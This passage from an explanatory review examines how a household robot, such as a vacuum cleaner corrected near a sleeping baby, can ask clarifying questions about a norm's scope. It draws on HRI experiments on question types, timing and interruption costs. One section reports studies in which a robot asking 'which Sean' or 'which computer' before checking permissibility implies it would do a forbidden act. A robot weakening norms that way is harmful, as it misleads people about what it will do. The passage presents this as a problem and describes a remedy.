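| Value test | Can f be f₁? | "May I vacuum the other bedroom?" |
| Value request | What can f be? | "Which rooms should I stay out of?" |

A parent who means H3 (never where someone is asleep) could fairly answer the relevance test with "yes, it depends where she's sleeping" or "no, it's about the baby". If those replies are equally likely, the test gains 0.63 bits, instead of the full bit it would gain by cleanly separating H1 and H2 from H3 and H4. "Is it only this room?" is clearer and gains nearly a full bit.

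A full answer to the value request would remove all 1.85 bits of the robot's uncertainty, because "just the nursery", "the bedrooms", "wherever someone's sleeping" and "all of them, while she's asleep" each point to a different scope. The answer could also name a scope that isn't on the list, such as "the ones with wool rugs". However, a tired parent may just say "this one", which a parent might say with any of the four scopes in mind.

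### Which questions people ask, and which they like

Cakmak and Thomaz expected that the questions people usually ask would also be easy for people to answer, so they began with human learners. Twelve people each learned four tasks from pairs of short videos. One task was to build a "sandwich" out of coloured circles, and another was to move a block over a bin as if shaking salt. For each task, they had to ask at least three questions and then perform the task from new starting positions. On average, they asked about 41 questions in 25 minutes.

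Of these questions, 82% were about features, 14% asked for a verdict and 4% asked for a demonstration. The learners used the first three forms of feature question about equally often, but only 10% of their feature questions were open value requests. Yes-or-no questions made up 81% of the total. People also often used their hands, for example holding up a green circle while asking whether the top layer had to be green. A vacuum cleaner could similarly turn towards the kitchen when asking about it.

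These figures don't measure how often people would ask "why", because the researchers told participants not to ask about the purpose of a task. They reasoned that explaining it to a robot would be impossible. That was reasonable in 2012, but current language models can make good use of an answer like "because the baby's asleep".

In the second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour soda by moving its arm. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two scripted questions. It always asked for verdicts on pouring cereal and for demonstrations of adding salt. For pouring soda, it always asked about features of the task, with questions such as "Can I pour at different heights?"

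| | Verdict (cereal) | Demonstration (salt) | Feature (soda) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ranked it smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| People who ranked it easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Average seconds to ask | 14.1 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Average seconds to answer | 3.3 | 24.1 | 7.2 |

The ranking for smartness was statistically significant, but the ranking for ease was not (p = 0.21), so the experiment doesn't establish that verdicts are easier to give. The average answering time for feature questions falls to 4.1 seconds without the few cases in which the experimenter had to repeat the question. Each kind of question was paired with only one skill, so the skill itself might have affected the rankings, although the three skills were much alike.

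Seeming smart can help a robot get answers. Cakmak and Thomaz report from their earlier work that people sometimes ignore a robot's question, particularly when they think it is a bad one.

Feature questions can also greatly reduce the teaching a robot needs. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, used simulated answers to teach a robot nine spatial concepts, such as "near" and "upright". The robot learned all nine faster when it first asked three simple questions, such as whether the objects' sizes matter, and discarded irrelevant measurements. Without such questions, a robot has to learn what is irrelevant from hundreds of individual cases. An expert needed 2 minutes to give 100 verdicts and 10 minutes to give 100 demonstrations.

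The simulated teacher always answered the feature questions correctly. If it had wrongly said that size was irrelevant, the robot would have ignored size from then on, and later verdicts could not have corrected the mistake. A parent who says "no, the time of day doesn't matter" could also be wrong, so the robot should treat that answer as strong evidence without ruling out the time of day.

### A concrete case or the general rule

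The robot could ask about one job ("May I vacuum the living room now?") or about the rule ("May I vacuum any room where nobody's asleep?").

The parent can usually answer the concrete question well, because the situation is in front of them and they know things the robot has missed. But the answer doesn't reveal which of those things mattered. Perhaps the parent said yes because the dishwasher was drowning out the noise, or because it was nearly time to wake the baby anyway. The robot then has to work out how far the permission extends, just as it had to with the correction.

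Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to extend a verdict. A memory of past cases applies it to situations that look similar, while a rule learner applies it wherever the remaining candidate rules imply it. After a yes about the living room, the memory would allow vacuuming there during the next nap. The rule learner would rule out H4 (nowhere while anyone is asleep) and allow the kitchen as well. If the real reason for the yes was the dishwasher, both methods would wrongly allow vacuuming, and the rule learner would do so in more rooms.

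In their setting, a robot that is allowed to ask gets up to three questions over a series of jobs, and from each one it learns whether each action available at that moment is allowed. The vacuum cleaner could ask, "Which rooms can I do right now?" If the baby is asleep in the nursery and nobody else is asleep, the answer is "none" under H4, "everything except the bedrooms" under H2, and "everything except the nursery" under H1 or H3. This question gains 1.16 bits, more than any yes-or-no question can, and the parent still has to think only about the present. It can't separate H1 from H3, because they differ only at other times.

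The general question covers jobs that may not come up for weeks, but the parent has to imagine them and will probably forget some. A parent could say "yes, anywhere nobody's asleep" without thinking of the hall outside the nursery door. The parent and the robot may also disagree about what a word covers, such as whether the study counts as a bedroom because it has a sofa bed.

A sensible compromise is for the robot to ask the general question first and check the parent's answer when a borderline case comes up: "You said anywhere nobody's asleep. Does that include the hall outside her door?" The robot asks this second question only if it needs to clean the hall during a nap.

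### Asking about what people can easily judge

Information gain does not measure how hard a question is to answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) try to account for both informativeness and ease of answering in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*. Their robot hears an instruction such as "bring me a drink" and sees several drinks. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, describes each drink by its colour, size, shape, printed text, material and illustrations. The robot asks about the attribute with the highest information gain. If several attributes tie, it picks the one that people recall most easily.

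To learn what people recall, the researchers had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close it, and rank the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Printed text ranked first for books, drinks and treats. Colour ranked first for cups and trash cans, and shape ranked first for stuffed toys, which had no text. Size ranked last for every kind of object.

Terashima and colleagues then tested the method on photographs from a set of 120 scenes. Crowdworkers answered one question from each of three methods and ranked the questions by ease.

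| Method | Right object identified | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, with ties broken by ease of recall | 88.5% | 1.36 |
| Model writes any question it likes | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model picks one attribute itself | 73.7% | 1.97 |

For a shelf of books, the full method asked whether the person wanted the red, orange or white one. The model alone said there were several books, mentioned one about OpenCV, and asked which one to bring.

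The study didn't test a version that used information gain alone, so it doesn't show how much the survey of 1,200 people contributed. It also tested only one question per scene, in scenes where one well-chosen attribute was enough to identify the object. Because the method uses ease only to break ties, it will choose a difficult question over an easy one that gains slightly less information. It would be better to include each question's error rate when calculating the gain, as in the earlier comparison of Q1 and Q2.

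To ask about a norm, the robot would need to know which properties of a *situation* people can judge. Parents know which rooms they think of as bedrooms and whether the baby is asleep, but few could say how many decibels will wake her, even if the norm depends on that. So "Is the hall too close while she's asleep?" is a better question than "How loud can I be?"

### Showing what the robot has already learned

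People also draw conclusions about a robot from what it asks. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot arm that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. It asks by showing two movements and letting the person choose. The most informative pair may be a low movement that stacks the dishes and a high movement that doesn't. The person answers the question about height but also concludes, wrongly, that the robot hasn't learned to stack.

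Habibian and colleagues model this by assuming that people look at the last few questions and take the robot to be unsure about whatever differs between the options. Their robot chooses the question with the highest score:

score = information gain + λ × the person's belief in what the robot has actually learned

The belief term is the probability that the person would assign to the robot's true state of knowledge after seeing the question. The designer sets λ, and the researchers suggest starting at 1. As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, so its later questions increasingly serve to show what it knows.

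In an online survey, 50 people who saw only the robot's questions could tell which preferences it was unsure about, but those questions were designed purely to reveal this. The researchers then used a real robot arm to compare the combined score with information gain alone. Ten people answered eight questions with each version in each of three tasks. They rated the final behaviour about the same for both versions but found the combined version's questions easier to answer and more revealing.

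Another ten people taught the arm to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready. The arm was usually ready after two to four questions. With the combined version, people stopped after about six. With information gain alone, they never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all twelve. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People noticed this with the combined version, but with information gain alone they were unsure about everything, including what the robot had learned.

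These groups were small, and the questions were movements rather than sentences, but the idea is easy to apply to speech. If a parent has just said "Don't vacuum in here" and the robot asks "May I vacuum here when nobody's asleep?", the parent might think it wasn't listening. The robot could ask the same thing by saying "I'll stay out while she's asleep. Is it all right when the room's empty?" This also shows how the robot understood the correction and lets the parent object if it misunderstood.

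A robot can also show how confident it is by how it words a question. Cakmak and Thomaz noticed that learners added "right?" when they expected a yes, as in "I turn it clockwise, right?" A robot that is nearly sure could say "The kitchen's still fine, right?", but a distracted parent might simply agree.

### When a question sounds like an offer

A question can also give people a false idea of what the robot is willing to do. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?*, imagine someone telling a robot to run over Sean. The robot knows two Seans, so it asks which one. It may have a rule against running people over, but many dialogue systems ask about an ambiguous word as soon as they detect it, before they check whether the action is allowed.

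When a robot told to run over Sean asks which Sean the person means, the listener reasonably concludes that it would run over at least one of them. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) explains this with Grice's principle that cooperative speakers ask only for information they need. A robot that was going to refuse either way would have no use for the answer. Refusing after the person has named one Sean doesn't fully correct the impression, since the robot might still be willing to run over the other.

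The 2018 experiment tested whether people draw this conclusion. Sixty people read about two important laboratory computers and a robot with some basic ethical training. On a seven-point scale, they rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers, and how permissible the robot would think it was. Then 31 of them imagined telling the robot "Destroy the computer" and hearing it ask whether to destroy the one on the left or the one on the right. The other 29 imagined the same exchange with "inspect" instead of "destroy". Everyone then gave both ratings again.

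The ratings rose more in the "destroy" group, both for what the robot would think and for what the participants themselves thought. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a difference between the groups with how well they fit no difference, was about 9,400 for the robot's supposed view and 107 for the participants' own. Both values are strong evidence of a difference, but they don't measure its size.

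It is less clear what changed in people's minds. Jackson and Williams suggest that people may have become more tolerant of destroying valuable equipment, or may have inferred that these computers weren't valuable. The second would be less worrying, since it would be a mistake about the facts rather than a weaker norm.

Their remedy is to check every reading of the instruction before saying anything. The robot simulates each one and notes whether it would involve a forbidden action, lead to a forbidden result or be impossible. What it says depends on how many acceptable readings are left:

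1. If there are none, it explains why it can't carry out any of them.
2. If there is one, it says that it assumes the person meant that one, and does it.
3. If there are several, it asks the person to choose among those only.

For example, if someone asks for "the vase" and the robot isn't allowed to touch the fragile one, it says so and fetches the plastic one. If the parent says "Vacuum the bedroom" during the nap, the vacuum cleaner could say, "I'll do yours. I'm leaving the nursery because she's asleep." Jackson and Williams accept that the robot may guess wrong, and suggest that it ask for confirmation when a wrong guess would do serious harm.

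Some commands, such as "Take the thing to the place," have too many readings to list. In an earlier version of the paper, Jackson and Williams (2020) suggest that the robot name two or three likely readings, after checking that they are permissible, and add "or did you mean something else?" The robot could also just say which words it didn't understand.

In a test of the remedy, 80 people watched a video of a man alone in an office who asks a robot to steal the cash box. In one version, the robot asks whether he wants the green box or the red one. In the other, it says that it can't steal either, because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the second version thought the robot more intelligent (Bayes factor about 800) and its reply more appropriate (about 7,700). They also thought the theft less permissible (19) and were less likely to think the robot would find it permissible (about 12,900).

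The video with the question ended before the robot would have refused, so the comparison probably makes the old method look somewhat worse than it is. Nobody rated the theft before watching, so the refusal may have strengthened the norm against stealing or only avoided weakening it.

### Asking about the limits of a ban

"May I vacuum the living room while the baby sleeps?" asks whether the action is allowed, so unlike "Which computer should I destroy?", it doesn't imply that the robot would act regardless. Neither experiment tested questions like this. By Grice's reasoning, the risk of giving that impression should be much smaller, since the robot clearly needs the answer to follow the norm.

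The wording can bring the problem back, though. "Should I do the nursery now or in ten minutes?" presupposes that one of the two is fine. A long series of questions about exceptions might also make the ban seem negotiable, especially to a listening child. This probably matters little for vacuuming, but it could matter a good deal for "Don't give her anything with nuts in it", where "How about just a little?" would be a terrible question even if the robot did not plan to act without permission.

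The robot can lower the risk by stating the part of the norm it has accepted and asking how much further the norm goes: "I won't vacuum near anyone who's asleep. Should I stay out of the kitchen too?" Asking "Should I stay out?" instead of "May I?" also reduces the harm a careless yes can do. Suppose the parent isn't listening 10% of the time and then says yes to whatever the robot asks. A careless yes to "May I?" leads to a 5-point penalty for a violation if the norm forbids the job, while a careless yes to "Should I stay out?" leads to a 1-point penalty for a missed clean if the job is allowed.

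If p is the probability that the norm forbids the job, the average loss is 0.1 × p × 5 for "May I?" and 0.1 × (1 − p) × 1 for "Should I stay out?" For the living room with the grandparent asleep on the sofa, where p = 0.5, the losses are 0.25 and 0.05 points. For the living room during the baby's nap, where p = 0.2, they are 0.10 and 0.08, so the wording hardly matters. "May I?" is better when p is below 1/6, which is also the break-even point between acting and holding off.

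### Recording "not usually" and "not today"

Most of Simon's teachers answered its feature questions with a plain yes or no, but one complained afterwards that the right answer was "it depended". Another said yes about pouring cereal but wrote in the survey that it "would only work for a full box". Some participants didn't trust the robot to understand anything longer than a yes or no. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore recommend building robots that can interpret answers like "sometimes". Language models have made such answers much easier to interpret, but the robot still has to store them properly.

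Suppose the robot asks, "May I vacuum the living room while the baby sleeps?" The reply could affect the current job, the stored rule and the list of scopes differently.

| Reply | Now | Stored rule | List of scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | vacuum | permission | H4 becomes very unlikely |
| "Yes, unless Grandpa's asleep in there" | check the sofa | permission with an exception | only H3 fits |
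| "Only with the nursery door shut" | check the door | permission with a condition | add a version of H4 that depends on the door |
| "Not usually" | hold off | ban with unknown exceptions | H4 becomes likely, with exceptions |
| "Not today" | hold off | ban that ends tonight | H4 becomes slightly less likely |

The qualifications carry a lot of information. "Not today" suggests that other days are fine, because a parent who meant H4 would probably just have said no. A robot that dropped the word "today" would conclude that it should never vacuum during naps.

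Vague qualifications often justify a follow-up question. Suppose "usually" means nine times out of ten. If the parent says "usually, yes", the chance that the norm forbids the job is 0.1. That is inside the uncertainty band, so the robot would ask at every nap and earn 0.6 points each time. If it instead asks once "When isn't it all right?" and gets a condition it can check for itself, it earns 0.9 points per nap. The robot loses 0.3 points by asking the follow-up and recovers them after one nap. After "not usually", the robot would hold off every time, and knowing the exceptions would add only 0.1 points per nap, so recovering the 0.3 points would take three naps.

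Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, present a detailed design for storing such rules. TellOnce works with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software, but its users have the same habit of correcting one case and leaving the scope open. It handles a remark in several steps:

1. A language model checks whether the remark might contain a lasting correction. If so, it reads the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected and what is still acceptable.
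2. It decides how long the instruction should last. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is temporary, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for the project.
3. It stores each lasting rule with its scope, conditions, exceptions and the user's own words.
4. It compares the rule with those already stored, and may revise or replace one instead of adding another. An exception stays attached to the rule it modifies, and a requirement disappears only if the user explicitly withdraws it.
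5. Where possible, it prepares a check that can detect a violation in later work. It tries the check on examples that comply, violate the rule or fall outside its scope before using it.

So "be detailed this time" leaves a stored preference for short answers alone, whereas "from now on, be more detailed" changes it.

The researchers tested how well TellOnce sorts remarks, using 192 instructions. It correctly stored none of the 48 that applied only to the current task, and held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they should apply. It stored 113 of the 120 lasting ones. It got the whole decision right, including scope and conditions, in 175 of the 192 cases. Updating old rules was harder. In 16 test cases, it chose the right kind of change 15 times but applied it to the right rule only 13 times.

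Zhou and colleagues then let simulated users correct agents on one set of tasks and tested the agents on new tasks without further corrections. The figures show how often an agent violated at least one of the user's preferences.

| Model | Tasks | No memory | Best other memory system | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ClawArena (multi-step workspace tasks) | 100.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
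| GPT-5.6 Sol | MemoryArena (travel planning) | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ClawArena | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MemoryArena | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

The agents did their tasks about as well as before. Much of the improvement on ClawArena came from the checks. When GPT-5.6 Sol had the relevant rules only as text, it still violated preferences 55.5% of the time. A vacuum cleaner should therefore check its stored rules each time before it starts, as well as when it plans its day.

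Finding the right rule gets harder as rules accumulate. With 47 stored rules, TellOnce selected 93.3% of those that applied to a task, but with 497 it selected 80.0%. A household might reach 497 rules if one robot vacuums, cooks, tidies and does the laundry, though it may never have that many about vacuuming alone.

Some of TellOnce's design would need to change for a home. A coding task has a clear end, so TellOnce can let a temporary instruction expire when the task ends, but the vacuum cleaner has to give "not today" an expiry time. TellOnce also puts the user's current instructions ahead of stored rules, which is fine with one user, but in a family it would let a six-year-old overrule the parents. When a check for rule-breaking is inconclusive, TellOnce lets the work go ahead, but a robot that can't tell whether Grandpa is asleep on the sofa should look more closely, ask or hold off.

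TellOnce differs most in how it handles unclear corrections. It searches the conversation for clues, and if it still can't determine the scope, it stores no active rule and doesn't ask the user. If the robot did the same, "Don't vacuum in here" might have no effect on the next nap. The robot should instead store the part common to every candidate scope, which is no vacuuming in the nursery while the baby is asleep there, and keep the rest as a question for the parent.

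## How much questioning people accept, and when

The calculations so far have penalized the robot 0.3 points for each question, an invented number. Experiments with people give some idea of a realistic penalty. People's reactions depend on how often the robot asks, when it asks, and who decides whether it may ask.

### Constant, occasional and invited questions

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach the robot Simon to recognise pairs of paper shapes. A "house", for example, was any pink triangle above any square. The teacher put two shapes in front of Simon and said whether they made a house, or tested Simon by asking it. Everyone taught four versions of the robot:

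- The silent version never asked anything.
- The constant version requested a particular new example after every one the teacher labelled.
- The occasional version did so only when the last example had taught it nothing, or when it could already classify more than 80% of the possible pairs.
- The invited version asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

Only 6 of the 24 teachers taught the concept exactly to the version of Simon that asked no questions. The other three versions learned significantly more accurately and from fewer examples, with no significant difference among them. Simon therefore did not learn measurably better by asking constantly than by asking occasionally, although a harder task might have shown a difference.

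People enjoyed teaching Simon more when it asked questions, and thought it more intelligent. They were divided about the constant version. One teacher found it easy "because I didn't have to think", while others felt bombarded or sidelined. On a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon did), teachers rated the constant version 4.46 on average, significantly higher than any other version. When they had to choose between the occasional and invited versions, two thirds chose the invited one. The rest preferred not having to remember to invite questions, and some teachers of the invited version did forget, so Simon asked them none.

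The concept being taught and practice may have affected the ratings behind these preferences, because a given version always came with the same concept and everyone began with the silent version.

Cakmak and colleagues also told teachers that they didn't have to do what Simon asked. Teachers answered a larger share of the constant version's questions than of the other two versions' questions, although the researchers had expected them to ignore the constant version most. The other two probably got fewer answers because they asked more useless questions. Simon could request only one new shape at a time, so it sometimes had to ask for a pair it could already classify before it could ask for the pair it needed. This happened more often late in a lesson, when the occasional version asked most of its questions. Some teachers noticed, tested Simon on the requested pair and found that it could already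 classify it.

Teachers turned down a larger share of the useful questions when Simon asked constantly, so both the number of questions and their quality seem to matter. A vacuum cleaner that asks "May I vacuum the nursery now?" during a nap wastes a question and may make the parent less willing to answer the next one.

*Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, describes an earlier pilot with nine people. Simon could not speak yet, so it asked by pointing, looking at a group of shapes and lighting up its ears in the colour it was requesting. Five of the seven people who saw these gestures misread them, and they took 32 minutes on average to teach four concepts, compared with 22 for the other four participants. The two who understood the gestures both wanted more control over the lesson. One of them felt like "disobeying" Simon and sometimes gave in out of pity.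 The two whose robot never asked anything wished that it would, or that they could ask it what it didn't understand. Nine people are too few to establish much, but people in the larger study also wanted the robot to ask questions and the teacher to stay in charge.

### During the job or afterwards

Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared asking questions during a task with asking them afterward in *EgoAsk*. Eighteen people wearing smart glasses put away household objects, five at a time, in a laboratory set up as a home. The glasses let a robot see what they were handling. Its task was to learn details such as whose each object was, what they used it for and where it belonged.

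In one round, people told the robot whatever they thought it should know. In another, it asked its questions once they had finished tidying and moved away from the table. In a third, it asked questions such as "What do you usually drink from this cup?" while they tidied. The robot sought the same information in both questioning rounds and could ask up to three questions per object. The order of the rounds varied. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7, where higher means more of a burden, and the number of people who ranked each round first.

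| | No questions | Questions afterwards | Questions during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Working out what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Recalling what they had done with an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Ranked first by | 2 people | 5 people | 11 people |

Overall workload did not differ significantly across the three rounds. But people found it significantly harder to work out what the robot needed when it asked nothing, and to recall what they had done when it asked afterwards. The recall result comes from a single questionnaire item, because answers to the three items meant to measure this burden were inconsistent. The evidence on interruption is weaker. Questions during the task scored higher for interruption than questions afterwards in a direct comparison, but only just significantly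 (p = 0.046), and the test across all three rounds was not significant (p = 0.096).

The first column suggests that keeping the robot quiet doesn't always spare people effort. Eleven of the 18 ranked the round without questions last, because they had to guess what the robot was missing and worried about leaving something out. A parent who says "Don't vacuum in here" to a robot that just stops also has to guess how much it understood.

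In interviews, participants explained why they differed over timing. One said, "I'd rather be interrupted a few times on the spot than keep worrying afterwards." Another preferred to answer later, somewhere comfortable, even if it meant having to remember more. One found the many detailed questions disruptive, and another had moved on to new objects while the robot was still asking about the first. This last complaint arose partly because the system was slow, so a faster one might interrupt people less than these ratings suggest.

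Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026) got what looks like the opposite result in *ProCompNav*. Their robot searches a simulated home for a particular piece of furniture and asks the owner about it. In an online study without a physical robot, 20 people each answered three yes-or-no questions under two schedules. In one, they waited nearly three minutes and then got all three questions about five seconds apart. In the other, they waited about a minute before each question. They could do other work while they waited.

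Fourteen of the 20 people preferred to get the questions together. That is only mild evidence, since 20 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. People also answered slightly faster when the questions came together, with a median of 5.3 seconds compared with 6.3.

The two results fit together if we consider what people had to remember. Hu and colleagues had the robot ask about an object that was often still in the person's hand, so interrupting made the question easier to answer. Kwon and colleagues kept a picture of the furniture on the screen throughout, so people had nothing to remember. Spreading out the questions had no such benefit and interrupted their other work three times instead of once.

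The vacuum cleaner should therefore ask immediately when the answer depends on something the parent will soon forget, such as whether the noise from the kitchen just now was too loud. Other questions, such as "May I vacuum the other bedroom when nobody's asleep?", can wait until the evening.

### What interruptions do to people and to their opinion of the robot

Two older experiments looked at people who were busy with something else. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, by Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), 30 young adults walked to one of four stations while trying to keep ten words in mind. A robot fetched the pen they would need there. At the start of the walk or partway through, the robot asked a question from 1.2 to 5 metres away. It asked whether they were going to a specific station, whether their station's name included a certain shape, or which station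 they were going to. Each person did one trial without a question and then 15 with one.

The questions hardly affected memory, with a significant drop in only one of 27 comparisons with the trial without a question. In that case, the robot asked from 5 metres away. But people rated the robot significantly less helpful when it asked a question, whatever the distance, timing or wording, though often by less than a point on a five-point scale. They found it significantly more distracting only when it asked from 5 metres away or asked the open question. Asking at the start or partway through made no significant difference.

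The trial without a question always came first, so some of the drop in ratings may reflect boredom or fatigue. The robot also fetched the right pen whatever people answered, which gave anyone who noticed good reason to find the question unhelpful. People might rate a robot more highly if it visibly acted on their answers. For example, a parent who says the living room is fine to clean, and then sees the robot clean it, can tell why the robot asked.

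Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, tested whether a robot does better by waiting for a good moment. Their analysis covers 42 people who assembled wooden structures in a mock factory, with breaks in between. A robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own structure. For a third of the participants, it approached after a random wait of up to 37 seconds. For another third, software estimated from the robot's camera whether the person looked free, using cues such as posture, gaze and nearby objects. For the rest, a human operator made that judgment from the video.

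| | Random wait | Software | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions that came in the middle of building | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Requests ignored per person (median) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Seconds until the person began to help (median) | 48.2 | 21.0 | 12.4 |
| Rating for timing and considerateness (out of 10) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The delays in the third row are for visits on which the robot arrived while the person was building. The software did significantly better than random waiting on the share of interruptions and the rating. The difference in delay was marginal (p = 0.08), and there was no difference in ignored requests. The robot did significantly better with the human operators than with random waiting in all four rows. People completed about the same number of tasks in all three groups.

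In both experiments, interruptions had almost no effect on how much work people got done, but people still minded them. Those whom the robot interrupted at bad moments made it wait or ignored it. Banerjee and colleagues used vision software from 2018, and current models would probably recognise a busy person more reliably. But even the two human operators, who had the same instructions, did not fully agree on when to interrupt. One never interrupted anybody in the middle of building, while the other occasionally did, usually when the person had nearly finished.

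### Just after a rebuke

None of these experiments had a robot question someone who had just told it off, so the robot at the nursery door has to extrapolate from mixed evidence.

In the robot's favour, the parent has already stopped what they were doing to address it. Much of the harm that Banerjee and colleagues found came from approaching people in the middle of something else, and here the parent approached the robot. The parent also still remembers the reason for the objection. If the robot waits until evening to ask why it had to stay out, the parent has to reconstruct the afternoon, as the people who answered after tidying did. The parent is also probably standing close by, which was the better place to ask in the experiment with the pens.

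However, the volunteers in these studies had agreed to help a robot, and most were calm. A parent who has just heard a vacuum cleaner start up beside a sleeping baby may take any question as an argument. Telling the robot to stop is not an invitation to ask questions, so the preference for invited questions may count against asking straight away. Talking at the nursery door could itself also wake the baby.

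My guess is that one short question is acceptable if the robot stops immediately, moves away from the door and shows that it has understood. If a parent still looks annoyed, the robot could send the same question to their phone later.

A direct test would not be hard to run. People would correct a robot, which would then ask a question at once, an hour later or not at all. Researchers would record how annoyed people were and how accurately they answered.

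### Weeks of questions and different people

These experiments were all short, with the tidying session taking about an hour, the mock factory 50 minutes and the online study under ten. They show how people react to a robot's first questions, when answering is still a novelty. The people who called Simon's questions fun might feel differently after a few weeks of answering them.

Repetition could also make things easier, because the robot should have less to ask as it learns the household's rules. The trained robots of He and colleagues asked less over several simulated days, but simulated people don't get tired of being asked. For long-term use, the short studies suggest at most that the robot should remember the answers it gets and repeat back what it has stored. One participant complained to Hu and colleagues that the robot's reply, "Okay, I've remembered it", didn't reveal what it had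 remembered.

The differences between people are clearer. A third of Simon's teachers preferred occasional questions to invited ones, 7 of the 18 people who tidied did not rank questions during the task as their first choice, and 6 of 20 in the online study liked their questions spread out. These minorities are large enough that a robot that always follows the majority's preference will annoy many owners.

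How much questioning the same person accepts also changes from hour to hour. One of the people who liked answering questions while tidying still wanted a way to pause them when busy. A household robot could show a small light when it has a question and let the parent decide when to hear it. This would give parents the control that most of Simon's teachers wanted, without their having to remember to ask whether the robot has questions. The robot would still have to speak up about anything urgent, such as broken glass in the nursery.

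Most of the participants were also young, and many were students. The experiments included hardly any grandparents or parents of babies.

### What to charge for a question

A cost of 0.3 means that the parent would accept at most ten questions to gain three extra cleans. Suppose a clean is worth the ten minutes the parent would need to vacuum the living room by hand. The robot is then treating each question as if it took three minutes of the parent's time. Hearing and answering a yes-or-no question takes perhaps ten seconds, which would make the cost less than 0.02.

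If time were all that mattered, the robot should ask whenever the probability that the norm forbids a job is between about 0.003 and 0.98, so it would hardly ever stop asking. But people rated the robot lower even when its questions didn't harm their work, which shows that a question bothers them more than the lost time alone would suggest. Nobody has converted those ratings into cleans, so 0.3 is still a guess, though a more reasonable one than 0.02.

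Counting questions is a poor way to measure the burden on the person answering, because some kinds take longer to answer than others. Kwon and colleagues compared their system, which asks yes-or-no questions, with an earlier one that asks open questions, such as what colour and material the cabinet is. In one set of simulated searches, their system asked an average of 2.2 questions and the earlier one asked 1.2. But when 20 people answered both kinds, the median time was 2.69 seconds for a yes-or-no question and 9.25 for an open one. At those speeds, the 2.2 yes-or-no questions would take about 6 seconds and the 1.2 open questions about 11.

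All 20 people preferred the yes-or-no format. That must be partly because they had to answer only 13 yes-or-no questions, compared with 27 open ones, but the difference in time per question doesn't depend on the number of questions.

Counting questions also leaves out other burdens on the people who answer them. The limit on questions was the same during the tidying task as afterwards, but people found different things difficult in each case. They disliked getting no questions most of all. *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (Cakmak, 2012) treats control, clarity, people's willingness to answer and their mistakes as separate problems for a robot that asks questions.

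A better penalty for asking would have at least two parts, one for interrupting the parent and one for each answer. If these are 0.25 and 0.05 points, the penalty for a single question is still 0.3, but it is 0.4 for three asked together and 0.9 for three spread over the day. This changes which questions are worth asking. After "not usually", the follow-up question about exceptions would have taken three naps to make up for a 0.3-point penalty. If the robot asks while the parent is still listening, the penalty is only 0.05, and one nap is enough.

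The robot shouldn't push this too far, because each answer probably becomes more of a burden once people feel bombarded. It should also adjust its estimates of both burdens, interrupting and answering, to the household. If a parent often ignores its questions, the robot should raise its estimate of the burden of interrupting, and if a parent invites questions, it should lower that estimate to almost nothing. Just after a rebuke, the parent has already broken off what they were doing, so a question should disrupt little, but the robot has to allow for annoyance, and no one has measured how much.

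## How much asking improves the learned rule

Answering a question takes some of the parent's time and patience, but should give the robot a better rule. The calculations of this benefit in earlier sections used invented probabilities. Measuring it requires an experiment, and few researchers have run one that separates the effect of asking from the effects of everything else a robot does.

### What a fair test needs

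Suppose researchers correct two robot vacuum cleaners in the nursery and let only one ask a question. At the baby's next nap, they tell both to vacuum the nursery, and both stay out. All four candidate scopes forbid vacuuming there during a nap, so the test shows no benefit from asking. A useful test needs situations where the scopes differ on whether vacuuming is allowed, such as the empty nursery, the parents' bedroom with nobody asleep, the living room with a grandparent asleep on the sofa, and the kitchen during the baby's nap.

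The test has to count needless refusals as well as violations. With the probabilities and values used so far, a robot that asks nothing vacuums only the parents' bedroom, while a robot that starts with Q1 ("May I vacuum here when nobody is asleep?") can vacuum two of the four rooms whatever the parent answers. The table shows the averages over the four jobs.

| | No question | Q1 first |
|---|---|---|
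| Allowed jobs done | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Allowed jobs refused | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Violations | 0.1 | 0 |

Most of the benefit is in the second row. Researchers who counted only violations would miss it and would rate a robot that never leaves its dock as highly as the one that asked.

Finally, the two robots being compared should differ only in whether they ask questions. *CLARA* (2026) describes a system that asks people how they want objects arranged. This system produced more accurate arrangements than another leading system, but the two may differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show how much the questions helped.

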